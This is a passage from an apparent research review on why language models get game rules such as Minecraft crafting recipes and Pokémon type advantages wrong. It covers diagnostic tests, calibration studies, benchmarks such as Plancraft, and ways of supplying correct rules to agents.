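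This is good evidence that plain marking favours guessing, but weaker evidence that marking made today's models guess, because the experiment changed the prompts and the scoring, not the training. Testing that claim would require training the same model under two marking schemes. The argument also doesn't explain why models deny premises, since on a question that has an answer, denial earns the same zero as abstention. Tests with deliberately false premises do reward denial, so models may have learned the habit from them, but nobody has shown this for the models in DeclineCraft.

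### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A penalty for errors helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A tester can check this by asking the model for a percentage confidence with each answer. The model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration alone is not enough. A model that knows 60% of recipes and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a player decide which recipes to check.

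ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

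Some of the questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models usually marked their answers as guesses by stating 25% confidence. This is encouraging, but the questions had four options, which made 25% the obvious number for a blind guess. A player's question about how to craft a compass has no options to provide that hint.

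Models do much worse on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average, but the actual rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by answering 10% every time. Predicting success on a research problem is different from judging whether a remembered recipe is right, but the result shows that a very capable model can greatly overestimate its own abilities.

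Weaker models can be just as overconfident about ordinary questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time.

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. When the researchers read the first signal and adjusted the output to match it, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. Their method needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outside testers, so a player using a commercial chatbot must rely on the stated confidence.

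## Finding the cause of a wrong step

Suppose a model's plan for a Minecraft expedition includes the step "craft a compass from four gold ingots and one redstone." Those ingredients make a clock, and a compass needs four iron ingots instead of the gold. The model may never have learned the compass recipe, may have learned it but failed to recall it, or may usually recall it correctly but have made a mistake while writing a long plan. The player ends up with a clock in every case, but the remedies differ. Adding the recipe to the prompt helps a model that lacks it, but helps less if the model lost track of its plan.

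### Possible causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the recipe, perhaps because the item is rare | Wrong answers however the tester asks, often different ones each time |
| It learned a recipe from another version or edition | The same wrong answer each time, and that answer is correct for another version |
| It filled a gap from a similar item or from real life | The answer fits a related item, or the real object of the same name |
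| It holds the recipe but fails to recall it | Wrong answers to some forms of the question and right answers to others |
| It overlooks information in the prompt | The answer stays wrong after the tester supplies the recipe |
| It knows the recipes but plans or counts badly | Each recipe is right when the tester asks for it alone, but the plan is wrong |

One error can have two of these causes. A missing recipe would explain why the model couldn't give the right answer, and the clock would explain why it output gold instead of copper.

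### A sequence of four tests

A tester can separate most of these causes by asking about the same item in four ways:

1. Ask for the recipe alone, several times, in a new conversation each time.
2. Ask in other forms. Reword the question, reverse it ("What do four iron ingots and one redstone make?"), offer multiple choices, and turn thinking on.
3. Put the correct recipe in the prompt and ask for the whole plan again.
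4. Put a changed recipe in the prompt, such as four copper ingots and one redstone, and ask for the plan once more. If an agent will carry out the plan, install a data pack so that the game applies the same change.

For the compass, the results point to causes as follows.

| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe alone | Iron | The error arose while the model was writing the plan |
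| Recipe alone | Gold every time | Confusion with the clock |
| Recipe alone | A different metal each time | A recipe the model never learned |
| Other forms | Iron in some of them | A recipe the model holds but does not always recall |
| Correct recipe supplied | The plan is right | A missing or unrecalled recipe |
| Correct recipe supplied | The plan still uses gold | Information in the prompt that the model overlooks |
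| Correct recipe supplied | The plan uses iron but mines only three ore | Bad arithmetic |
| Changed recipe supplied | The plan uses copper | A model that follows the prompt |
| Changed recipe supplied | The plan uses iron | Memory that overrides the prompt |

Testing a model with the correct recipe doesn't show where its answer came from. If the recipe lists iron and the model writes "iron", it may have used the prompt, or the prompt may have helped it remember. A changed recipe that lists copper instead is needed because the model can only get that answer from the prompt.

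A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having learned the recipe. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model that has learned the clock recipe can rule out gold for a compass without having learned the compass recipe. To test for an outdated recipe, the tester should also ask the question with the game version named. If a model includes a slime ball in the recipe for a lead until the question mentions Minecraft 1.21.6, it has probably learned both recipes and used the older one.

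The studies below each cover only part of this sequence, and several of them use facts from outside games.

### Missing recipes and recipes the model can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers in either task were right. It counted as known if the model passed the same threshold on four ordinary questions, two of them reversed.

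The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% or 12% with it. Small models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

Rare facts followed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited. If recipes behave like Wikipedia facts, a strong model that gets an obscure recipe wrong has often stored it.

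The two definitions somewhat exaggerate the difference. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four, so a single weak result counts as a recall failure. The effect of thinking is better evidence, because thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built for thinking had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This gap should have been smaller if thinking mainly helped models guess.

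Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question made it harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Rewording had no significant effect on overall performance in any of 104 comparisons, though individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A tester with time for only one variation should reverse the question rather than reword it.

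A tester could adapt the storage test to recipes by giving the model a wiki article that stops just before the ingredient list. Failure to supply the ingredients would suggest that the model never learned the recipe, but no test of this kind can prove that, because a different prompt might still elicit it.

### Right answers inside the model

With open models, researchers can look for the missing answer in the model's internal activity. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this with eight models of one to eight billion weights and 500 factual questions. In this test, a model always picks the next token with the highest score. If z<sub>right</sub> is the score of the right answer's first token and z<sub>rival</sub> is the score of its strongest competitor, the model starts correctly only when

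$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}} > 0$$

When the model started its answer wrongly, researchers checked whether its middle layers still ranked the right token above wrong answers of the same kind. A trained probe detected this in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Two other methods gave similar or higher rates, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. So the middle layers do rank the right token higher in some failures, but it is hard to identify which ones.

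They also found questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format and wrongly under another, such as one with a different instruction line. They copied the internal activity from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the model. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activity came from a different question. The model therefore had the information it needed, and the prompt's format affected whether the model used it.

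When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, the first token was right in at least 83% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can help diagnose an error but can't correct one for a player.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have also studied why a model answers when it lacks the fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals that mark a name as known or unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, most of which are off at any moment. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one signal that was active mainly on names the model knew facts about and another active mainly on names it did not. Both worked across basketball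 players, films, cities and songs, and the researchers found similar signals in Llama 3.1.

The "unknown" signal responded to combinations as well as single words. It was active on the invented song "Turquoise Submarine", although both words are ordinary, and more active on songs released after the training data ended. Minecraft's item names can also be new combinations of old words, such as "copper horse armor".

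To find out whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about a player who does not exist. The increases had to be large, about twice the normal strength of the activity in those layers, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. But removing the "unknown" signal made the model decline much less often, which suggests that the signal also affects behaviour in ordinary use.

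Familiarity with an item's name may explain some invented recipes. "Compass" is a common word, so a model may treat a question about crafting one as answerable even if it never learned the ingredients. The researchers did not test game items, so this is a guess. Two papers from July 2026 continue the work in Polish. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, which covers adapting the method, treats familiarity as a matter of degree. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* treats familiarity with a name as separate from the reliability of facts about it, so a model could be familiar with the word "compass" and still get the recipe wrong.

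### Correct recipes and failed plans

Giving a model the correct recipe helps separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by bad planning. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) uses a text version of Minecraft's crafting screen, where a model has to move items into the right slots within 30 steps. In one condition, the model could search for any item and get a correct recipe, including the position of each ingredient. The tasks below were all solvable, and the models could write out their thoughts in both conditions.

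| Model | Success without search | Success with search | Average searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 67% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 52% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 30% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 23% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 22% | 3.7 |

Missing recipes were clearly a large part of the problem for Llama 3.3 70B, whose success rate more than doubled once it had them. But it still failed a third of the tasks, including more than two-thirds of the hardest ones. The researchers' conventional planning program had solved every task, so the remaining failures were due to the model.

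A model can fail because it never searched for a recipe, so not all of these failures are planning failures. Qwen3 searched less than once per task on average, so its low score doesn't show how it would perform if it had every recipe. Llama 3.1 8B searched most often and still failed 78% of the time, which is better evidence of trouble with planning or placing items. A cleaner test would include all the necessary recipes in the prompt.

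### Information in the prompt that goes unused

Even then, a model may not use them. The experiments by Karim and colleagues on procedural hallucination show this failure in a very simple form. In symbols, if the prompt W contains a rule g that picks one value from a fixed set of candidates, the output Ŷ is a procedural hallucination when

$$\hat{Y}(W) \neq g(W)$$

In a harder task than the one with KEY1 and KEY2, a single key got three values in turn and the model had to report the first. Each prompt had about 50 candidate values. In the main tests, the filler text also repeated the competing value 12 times. A Minecraft equivalent would be a chat in which the player pastes the compass recipe, mentions gold a dozen times while discussing clocks, and then asks for the compass recipe.

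The effect of filler on accuracy varied widely between models. With 256 tokens of filler in the two-key task, Qwen2.5-3B was right in 11% of 800 trials and Gemma 2 2B in 99.5%. A 3B instruction-tuned Llama model kept 99% accuracy up to 512 tokens, then fell to 46% at 1,024 and 0% at 2,048.

Karim and colleagues divided the errors into wrong candidates and non-answers, where the model produced something that was not a candidate, such as punctuation. For Qwen2.5-3B with 1,024 tokens of filler containing the competing value, 97% of errors were wrong candidates. When the filler was a single repeated token, every error was a non-answer. The usual summary, that the model picks the wrong value, therefore depends on filler designed to include a competing value.

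They describe the loss of information as a ratio:

$$\eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

I<sub>avail</sub> is the amount of information about the right value in the model's internal state, and I<sub>used</sub> is the amount in its choice among the candidates. A ratio of I<sub>used</sub> to I<sub>avail</sub> well below one means that the model holds information it doesn't use. With 256 tokens of filler, the linear probe recovered the right value in 74% of wrong choices, which is evidence of such unused information. At 512 tokens the probe recovered 39%, and in the harder task only 12%. With longer filler, less information about the right value may remain in a form that a simple probe can read.

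Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens brought accuracy close to 100% in many conditions, but the Llama model's accuracy in the harder task at 2,048 tokens rose only from 0% to 0.3%. The researchers also designed controls with irrelevant or false reminders but did not report the results, so the reminders' format may account for part of the gain.

Results were less clear on a more natural task, in which models looked up values in notes. With 2,048 tokens of filler, reminders raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43% to 60% and Gemma 2 9B's from 82% to 100%. But with no filler, Llama scored only 43.5% and Gemma 33%, so distance can't be the main reason for their errors.

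### ADAM and Voyager under changed recipes

Yu and Lu changed the rules of Minecraft. Their agent, ADAM, starts with no information about what its actions do and works out each recipe by testing which items it can leave out. They compared it with Voyager, an agent that plays by writing code and relies on its language model's prior knowledge of Minecraft. Both agents used GPT-4 Turbo.

To make the changed game, Yu and Lu removed some dependencies between items and added others, so guides and wikis no longer matched the rules. Each agent had three runs of up to 200 steps, where a step is one complete action such as gathering wood. The table gives the average number of steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets. "Guided" Voyager had the test's goals added to its own list of things to try, and parallel ADAM ran several experiments at once.

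| Agent | Recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Normal | 8 (3/3) | 10 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 113 (2/3) |
| Voyager | Changed | 95 (2/3) | 152 (2/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Guided Voyager | Normal | 7 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 24 (3/3) | 75 (2/3) |
| Guided Voyager | Changed | 108 (2/3) | 176 (1/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| ADAM | Normal | 23 (3/3) | 33 (3/3) | 53 (3/3) | 68 (3/3) |
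| ADAM | Changed | 28 (3/3) | 52 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 109 (2/3) |
| Parallel ADAM | Normal | 12 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | 34 (3/3) |
| Parallel ADAM | Changed | 15 (3/3) | 31 (3/3) | 54 (3/3) | 61 (2/3) |

Under normal rules, Voyager made simple tools about three times as fast as ADAM, which had to work out every recipe. Under changed rules, Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one. ADAM took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the changed game was for an agent that didn't depend on remembered recipes.

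Three other agents (ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT) never made an iron tool under either set of rules. They needed 49 to 60 steps to make a wooden tool in the normal game and 76 to 91 in the changed one.

Voyager had only three runs in each game. Even if changing the recipes made no difference to its chance of making an iron tool, three successes and three failures would split by luck, with all the successes in one game and all the failures in the other, one time in ten. But Guided Voyager had the same result, and the combined six successes and six failures would split that way by luck only about once in 460 times. The averages also seem to cover only successful runs, so 95 steps is probably an underestimate of how long Voyager needed. It is therefore safe to conclude that Voyager did much worse in the changed game.

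The reason is less certain, because Voyager also received messages from its software. When it failed to craft something, a message listed the missing ingredients, such as seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. *PillagerBench* (2025), which tests teams of Minecraft agents, points out that one such message can reveal both what an action makes and what it needs. Yu and Lu left the messages on in the changed game and acknowledge that the messages may not have matched the new recipes. Voyager may have failed because it relied on its memory, because its software gave it the old recipes, or for both reasons.

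Among other differences between the agents, ADAM began its experiments with every item it had already discovered, so it did not have to gather them again. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester could run Voyager under both sets of rules, first with the messages corrected and then with them switched off.

Another of Yu and Lu's results suggests that accurate evidence can overcome a model's prior knowledge. In the test where Llama 2 had to infer recipes from an agent's records, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo led to the right result in all 35 attempts, with both normal and changed recipes.

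### Changed rules with the rules supplied

An agent in a changed game must both discover and follow the new rules. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) separated these tasks by giving an agent the rules. They altered Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, so that mining stone could yield diamonds, for example. The table shows a GPT-4 agent's average score over nine runs in the normal game and in a world with changed survival and crafting rules. The score combines the agent's success rates on 22 achievements.

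| World | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Changed | 1.3% | 9.2% |

Giving the agent the rules closed most of the gap, so its main difficulty was that it didn't know them. The remaining gap could mean that old habits still interfered, or that the changed world was harder. DreamerV3, which learned each world from scratch over a million steps, scored 15.9% in the changed world and 14.2% in the normal one, so by that measure the changed world was no harder. But DreamerV3 did worse in the changed world on another measure that also counts health gained and lost, so Tang and colleagues' results only suggest that old knowledge interferes.

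### Direct and inferred causes

In Minecraft, models failed tasks after looking up the correct recipes, which is direct evidence of planning failures. There is also direct evidence that models fail to recall facts they have stored and fail to use information in the prompt, but it comes from Wikipedia questions and artificial tasks, and the internal measurements come from small models. Researchers can only infer that a model never learned a recipe, after every other way of asking for it has failed.

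Testers mostly infer the remaining causes, an old version and a similar item, from the wrong answer. Gemini's search for Tea in Pokémon Blue looks like a mix-up of versions because Tea exists in the remakes, and using gold in a compass recipe looks like a mix-up with the clock. But Minecraft has hundreds of recipes and many versions, so a wrong answer may match one of them by chance. A tester can guard against this by writing down the expected wrong answer in advance. For every recipe that an update changed, the tester would record the old version and count how often the model's errors match it exactly.

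A related explanation is that models fill gaps with common words. Ruscio and Thompson found some support for this. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state across all the questions already favoured the wrong token it chose, and this preference was stronger for common tokens. But removing the part of the model's activity linked to word frequency produced the right token in no more than 5.4% of failures, so a preference for common words is at most a small part of the cause.

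Direct evidence that a wrong step comes from an older version of the game would require a training experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, removing only the pre-2025 lead recipe from one copy's text, and check whether only the copy trained on that recipe lists a slime ball as an ingredient.

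## Giving the model the correct rules

If a model gets a step wrong because it never learned a recipe or can't recall it, the obvious remedy is to give it the recipe before it acts. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

| Form of help | What the model gets | Errors it can remove | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes in the prompt | Exact ingredients, quantities and layout | Wrong and invented recipes | Bad planning; rules that recipe files omit, such as tool levels |
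| Wiki retrieval | Whole pages or passages | Gaps in any topic the wiki covers | Outdated pages; a relevant line lost in a long text |
| A procedure based on a guide | A short list of steps for the task | Overlooked recipes and skipped steps | Wrong clicks; assumptions that don't fit the player's situation |
| Facts computed from game data | A conclusion, such as which attack works best | Mistakes in combining rules | Anything the software doesn't calculate |
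| An expert on request | Advice on a particular problem | Missing rules and missing practical know-how | Vague advice; delay and cost |

The studies behind this table used different models, games and tasks, so their results can't rank the methods.

### Exact recipes in Plancraft

Plancraft is a good test of giving a model recipes because it leaves out everything in Minecraft except crafting. It represents the crafting screen as 46 numbered slots: nine for the grid, one for the result and 36 for storage. A model can move items between slots or smelt them. To turn a white bed green, for example, it has to smelt a cactus into green dye, put the dye and the bed in the grid, and take the green bed from the result slot. The inventory also holds items the task doesn't require.

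The recipes that models could search for came from the game's own files. Dagan and colleagues also collected pages from the Minecraft Wiki but did not use them in the experiments. The scores therefore reflect a perfect search, and searching real wiki pages could work less well.

Search more than doubled Llama 3.3 70B's overall success rate, but the gain depended on the kind of recipe.

| Kind of task | Without search | With search |
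|---|---|---|
| Smelting | 69% | 100% |
| Crafting with ingredients in any position | 57% | 80% |
| Crafting with ingredients in fixed positions | 25% | 80% |
| A mix of these | 12% | 42% |

Search helped most when the model had to know where the ingredients went as well as what they were. It helped less with tasks that combined different kinds of recipe, where the model also had to work out the order. With search, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B went from 18% to 98% on smelting, which takes one action, but only from 2% to 22% on recipes with fixed positions, which take more.

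Dagan and colleagues compared the models with a planner they had written by hand. The planner searches for a sequence of recipes that leads from the inventory to the target item, then converts each recipe into moves. The researchers had discarded any task that took it more than 30 steps, so its perfect score shows only that the tasks are possible, not that they are easy.

The planner also provides a standard for efficiency. When Llama 3.3 70B succeeded with search, it took about four more actions than the planner on average. An agent can occasionally use fewer actions than the planner, because the planner never smelts several items in one action. Still, once the rules are available as data, an ordinary program can do the planning, and the language model may be needed only to interpret the player's request.

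### Tasks that can't be done

Dagan and colleagues made 20 of the 117 test tasks impossible by removing a material the model needed. In some runs, the models had an extra action for declaring a task impossible, which ended the task. The researchers scored these declarations with F1, which combines the share of impossible tasks the model identified with the share of its declarations that were correct.

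Recipe search raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.45 to 0.71, which makes sense because a model can't tell that an ingredient is missing unless it knows the recipe. The smaller models did poorly even with search. GPT-4o mini scored 0.39 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.32, while a model that called every task impossible would have scored 0.29.

Some models also solved fewer of the solvable tasks when they could give up. With search available in both cases, the success rate fell from 22% to 12% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30% to 20% for Qwen3 30B, but only from 67% to 65% for Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who adds an option to give up should therefore count how often the agent abandons tasks it could have finished.

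### Later Plancraft scores

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have since run Plancraft with newer models, mainly to study teams of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget. Teams had a 39% to 70% lower success rate on Plancraft than a single agent, depending on how the team was organised. They argue that coordination uses up part of the budget and leaves each agent less room for reasoning. Crafting suits a single agent because each step depends on the result of the one before.

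*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used teams built around five GPT-5.4 agents. The best average success rate was 44.2%, after software had rewritten three agents' prompts. Llama 3.3 70B reached 67%, but it worked alone, with different tasks and prompts, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at crafting.

### The hay bales

Minecraft players usually grow wheat, but they can also craft nine wheat from one hay bale. *MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong et al., 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had 39 hay bales, an open crafting table and the instruction to craft wheat. The agent mistook the bales for wheat seeds in the picture of its inventory. It then wrote that Minecraft has no recipe for wheat and gave up on its first step. Partway through its reasoning, it had written that wheat can be crafted, but it retracted this.

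Another agent based on the same model had a short procedure drawn from wiki pages. It recognised the hay bales, put one in the grid and had nine wheat after 40 steps. The procedure supplied the missing recipe and may also have helped the agent read the picture by specifying what to look for.

Something similar happened when the agent had to craft a stick with 32 bamboo in its inventory. Without a guide, it looked for wooden planks until it ran out of its 60 steps, but with a guide it crafted the stick from bamboo. Planks are the usual ingredient, so the agent had a correct recipe but not the one that suited its inventory.

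These two cases come from a study of 130 tasks. Thirty were in Minecraft, with ten each of mining, crafting and smelting, and the others involved desktop software, the card game Doudizhu and mahjong. Che and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each Minecraft task, they chose three relevant wiki pages, which together averaged about 174,000 characters. The pages gave recipes, uses and sources of items, but no route through the particular world.

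Some agents got the full pages. For others, the model first condensed the pages into short procedures, each with steps and an expected result. After each attempt, the same model read the record of play, judged whether the agent had completed the task, and revised the procedure. The table gives average Minecraft scores for the six models.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No guide | 43.9% |
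| Full wiki pages | 42.2% |
| Short procedures, first attempt | 43.9% |
| Short procedures, fifth attempt | 47.8% |
| Short procedures, stopping at the first attempt judged successful, with a maximum of five | 66.1% |

The full pages made almost no difference on average. The average fell by 1.7 points, or half a task out of 30, while Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a whole task between two identical runs without a guide. Individual models changed more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed one more task with the pages, while Gemini completed three fewer and Qwen3.6-Plus two fewer. Che and colleagues suggest that the pages also contain procedures for other tasks and assume starting conditions that may not hold.

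Short procedures didn't raise the average on the first attempt either. The much higher score of 66.1% partly reflects extra tries, since the agent without a guide had only one. On the fifth attempt, with the most heavily revised procedures, the agent scored only about four points higher than it did without a guide. This suggests that much of the improvement came from trying again and stopping after a success. The wheat case therefore shows that a guide can correct a false belief about a recipe, but not that guides usually improve results so much.

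Retrieval has a clearer effect when a model only has to answer a question. In the DeclineCraft test, it nearly tripled average accuracy and made models more likely to acknowledge when they lacked an answer. An agent, by contrast, has to find the relevant line in a page, match it to its inventory and carry it out. Newer models can probably also produce most common recipes without help, so supplying the recipes removes fewer errors than it did for the Plancraft models.

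The length of the guide can matter too. If each of Plancraft's 634 recipes took about 100 characters, the whole list would be around 63,000 characters, just over a third as long as those three wiki pages. Software can shorten the list further by including only the recipes that lead to the goal. For wheat, that would put the hay bale recipe at the top of the prompt.

### Type advantages in Pokémon battles

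Software can also apply a rule itself and give the model only the conclusion. An early example is PokéLLMon, a GPT-4 agent that Hu, Huang and Liu (2024), in *POKÉLLMON*, built to fight Pokémon battles. Every attack has one of 18 types, such as fire or water, and every Pokémon has one or two. An attack's type can double its damage, halve it, cancel it or leave it unchanged. If m(a, d) is the multiplier for attack type a against defending type d, the multiplier for a Pokémon with types d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> is

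$$M = m(a, d_1) \times m(a, d_2)$$

Charizard, for example, has the types fire and flying. Water does double damage to fire and normal damage to flying, so a water attack on Charizard does double damage. A fire attack does half the normal damage.

GPT-4 sometimes invented or reversed type advantages, for example by sending a grass-type Pokémon to face a fire-type one. Hu and colleagues quizzed it on all 324 pairs of attacking and defending types. They report an accuracy of 84%, but the counts in their table add up to 262 correct answers, or 81%. A model that always answered "normal damage" would have got 63%. GPT-4 recognised only 32 of the 61 pairs in which the attack does half damage.

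They then added information to its prompt and had it play 100 battles with each version against a bot that follows fixed rules.

| Information in the prompt | Battles won |
|---|---|
| Current state and a log of earlier turns | 26% |
| The same, plus feedback on how well earlier actions worked | 36% |
| With feedback and descriptions of moves and abilities | 40% |
| With feedback and type advantages | 55% |
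| With feedback, descriptions and type advantages | 58% |

The descriptions came from Bulbapedia, a Pokémon wiki. Adding type advantages raised the win rate by 19 points, which is unlikely to be luck, but the four-point gain from adding descriptions could easily be luck. The difference doesn't prove that computed facts work better than wiki text in general, because the two additions covered different rules. GPT-4 already had each Pokémon's types in its prompt, so adding the type advantages meant it didn't have to remember and combine the rules on every turn.

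Any mistake in the supplied facts affects the model's decisions. Hu and colleagues give a sample prompt line that wrongly describes Charizard as weak to fire, though the error may be only in the paper, not in the software. A developer can guard against such errors by generating every line from the game's type chart and testing a few against the game.

Knowing the type advantages also didn't enable the agent to plan long-term. In online battles against human players, the finished agent won 54% of its battles when opponents played normally, but only three of 16 against players who wore it down by repeatedly healing. To win those, it would have needed to spend several turns strengthening one Pokémon before attacking.

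### Asking an experienced player

Some useful knowledge isn't a rule of the game. A Minecraft player who needs stone usually digs down, but recipe files don't include this advice. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built an agent that can ask a person for this kind of help. Their starting agent planned with Alibaba's Qwen-plus model and had only images to guide its movements. One of its plans was to mine stone by hand, although stone drops nothing without a pickaxe. At other times it wandered the surface looking for stone or searched for wood in a desert.

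The improved agent first tries to solve a problem itself. If it fails the same part of a task more than three times in a row, a second model questions the expert and turns the answers into a new plan. The researchers had used general question-answering data with no Minecraft content to train this second model to ask for information, so its Minecraft advice had to come mainly from the expert.

Ten people with Minecraft experience each helped with 15 tasks. In a simpler version, the expert read a log of the agent's actions and gave advice directly.

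| Difficulty | Example | No expert | Direct advice | Advice through the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Crafting table | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | Wooden sword | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| Hard | Stone pickaxe | 10% | 68% | 82% |

Most of the improvement on hard tasks came simply from having expert advice. The second model added another 14 points and cut the expert's time per hard task from 310 seconds to 79. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the second model's ability to ask about unstructured or incomplete advice before writing the plan.

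They argue that a wiki would not be enough, because an agent could learn from it that stone requires a pickaxe, but not that it is wandering on the surface. This is plausible, but they did not test an agent with a wiki. They also don't report how many failures came from missing rules and how many from missing know-how. Game data could have corrected the plan to mine stone by hand without human help, so it is unclear how much of the 72-point gain on hard tasks required a person.

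### Having a rule and applying it

A model can have the right recipe and materials and still fail. In one Plancraft task, Llama 3.1 8B had to make light gray glazed terracotta, a decorative block. The recipe is to smelt one light gray terracotta, and the model had one. Without search, it invented a recipe that involved clay, then looked for concrete powder and water. With search, it found the correct recipe, but when it also had the option to give up, it declared the task impossible. It explained that it had no light gray terracotta, only a single one in the wrong slot, and it named the result slot, which has nothing to do with smelting.

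Models can also misread their inventory. When Dagan and colleagues replaced the text description with a picture, GPT-4o mini's success rate without search fell from 7% to 2% and Gemma 3 27B's from 12% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, still mistook hay bales for seeds. Even the agent that crafted the wheat miscounted, reporting 35 bales left after using one of 39.

A model can also fail to look up a rule. Dagan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,145 of their planner's solutions, which raised its success rate from 4% to 40%. But the solutions contained no searches, and when the trained model could search for recipes, it did so in fewer than one task in ten, and its success rate barely changed.

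Che and colleagues examined the Minecraft tasks that four models still failed with revised procedures. Three of the models had mostly acted on the wrong thing on the screen or run out of steps. Longer guides are unlikely to fix such errors. A text list of the inventory would keep the model from misreading pictures. Software can add up the materials for the whole plan, automatically look up the recipe for the current step, and reject a claim that a task is impossible if a planner finds a way to do it.

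## Correcting an agent's beliefs from its failures in the game

In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent needed an iron nugget and was carrying two iron ingots. A Minecraft player can craft nine nuggets from one ingot, but the agent dug for a nugget instead, which never works. It also wrongly listed iron ore and a crafting table as requirements. The agent learned only that its attempt had failed.

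If the game reports only "failed", there are at least three possible explanations. The recipe may be wrong, the action may be wrong (digging instead of crafting), or both may be right and the controller may have got stuck in deep water. An agent that rewrites its recipe after every controller failure will discard correct recipes, while one that always attributes failure to the controller will keep using a wrong recipe. The agent that Wang and colleagues started from struggled with both wrong plans and failed execution, and it never mined any iron ore without an expert's help.

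Some agents record more than whether an action succeeded or failed. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that logs the type of failure, changes to the inventory and signs that it has stopped making progress, then turns failures into "remedies" for later plans. This approach helps when the game supplies such details, but an agent can also make progress with less information.

### Predicting recipes and verifying them in play

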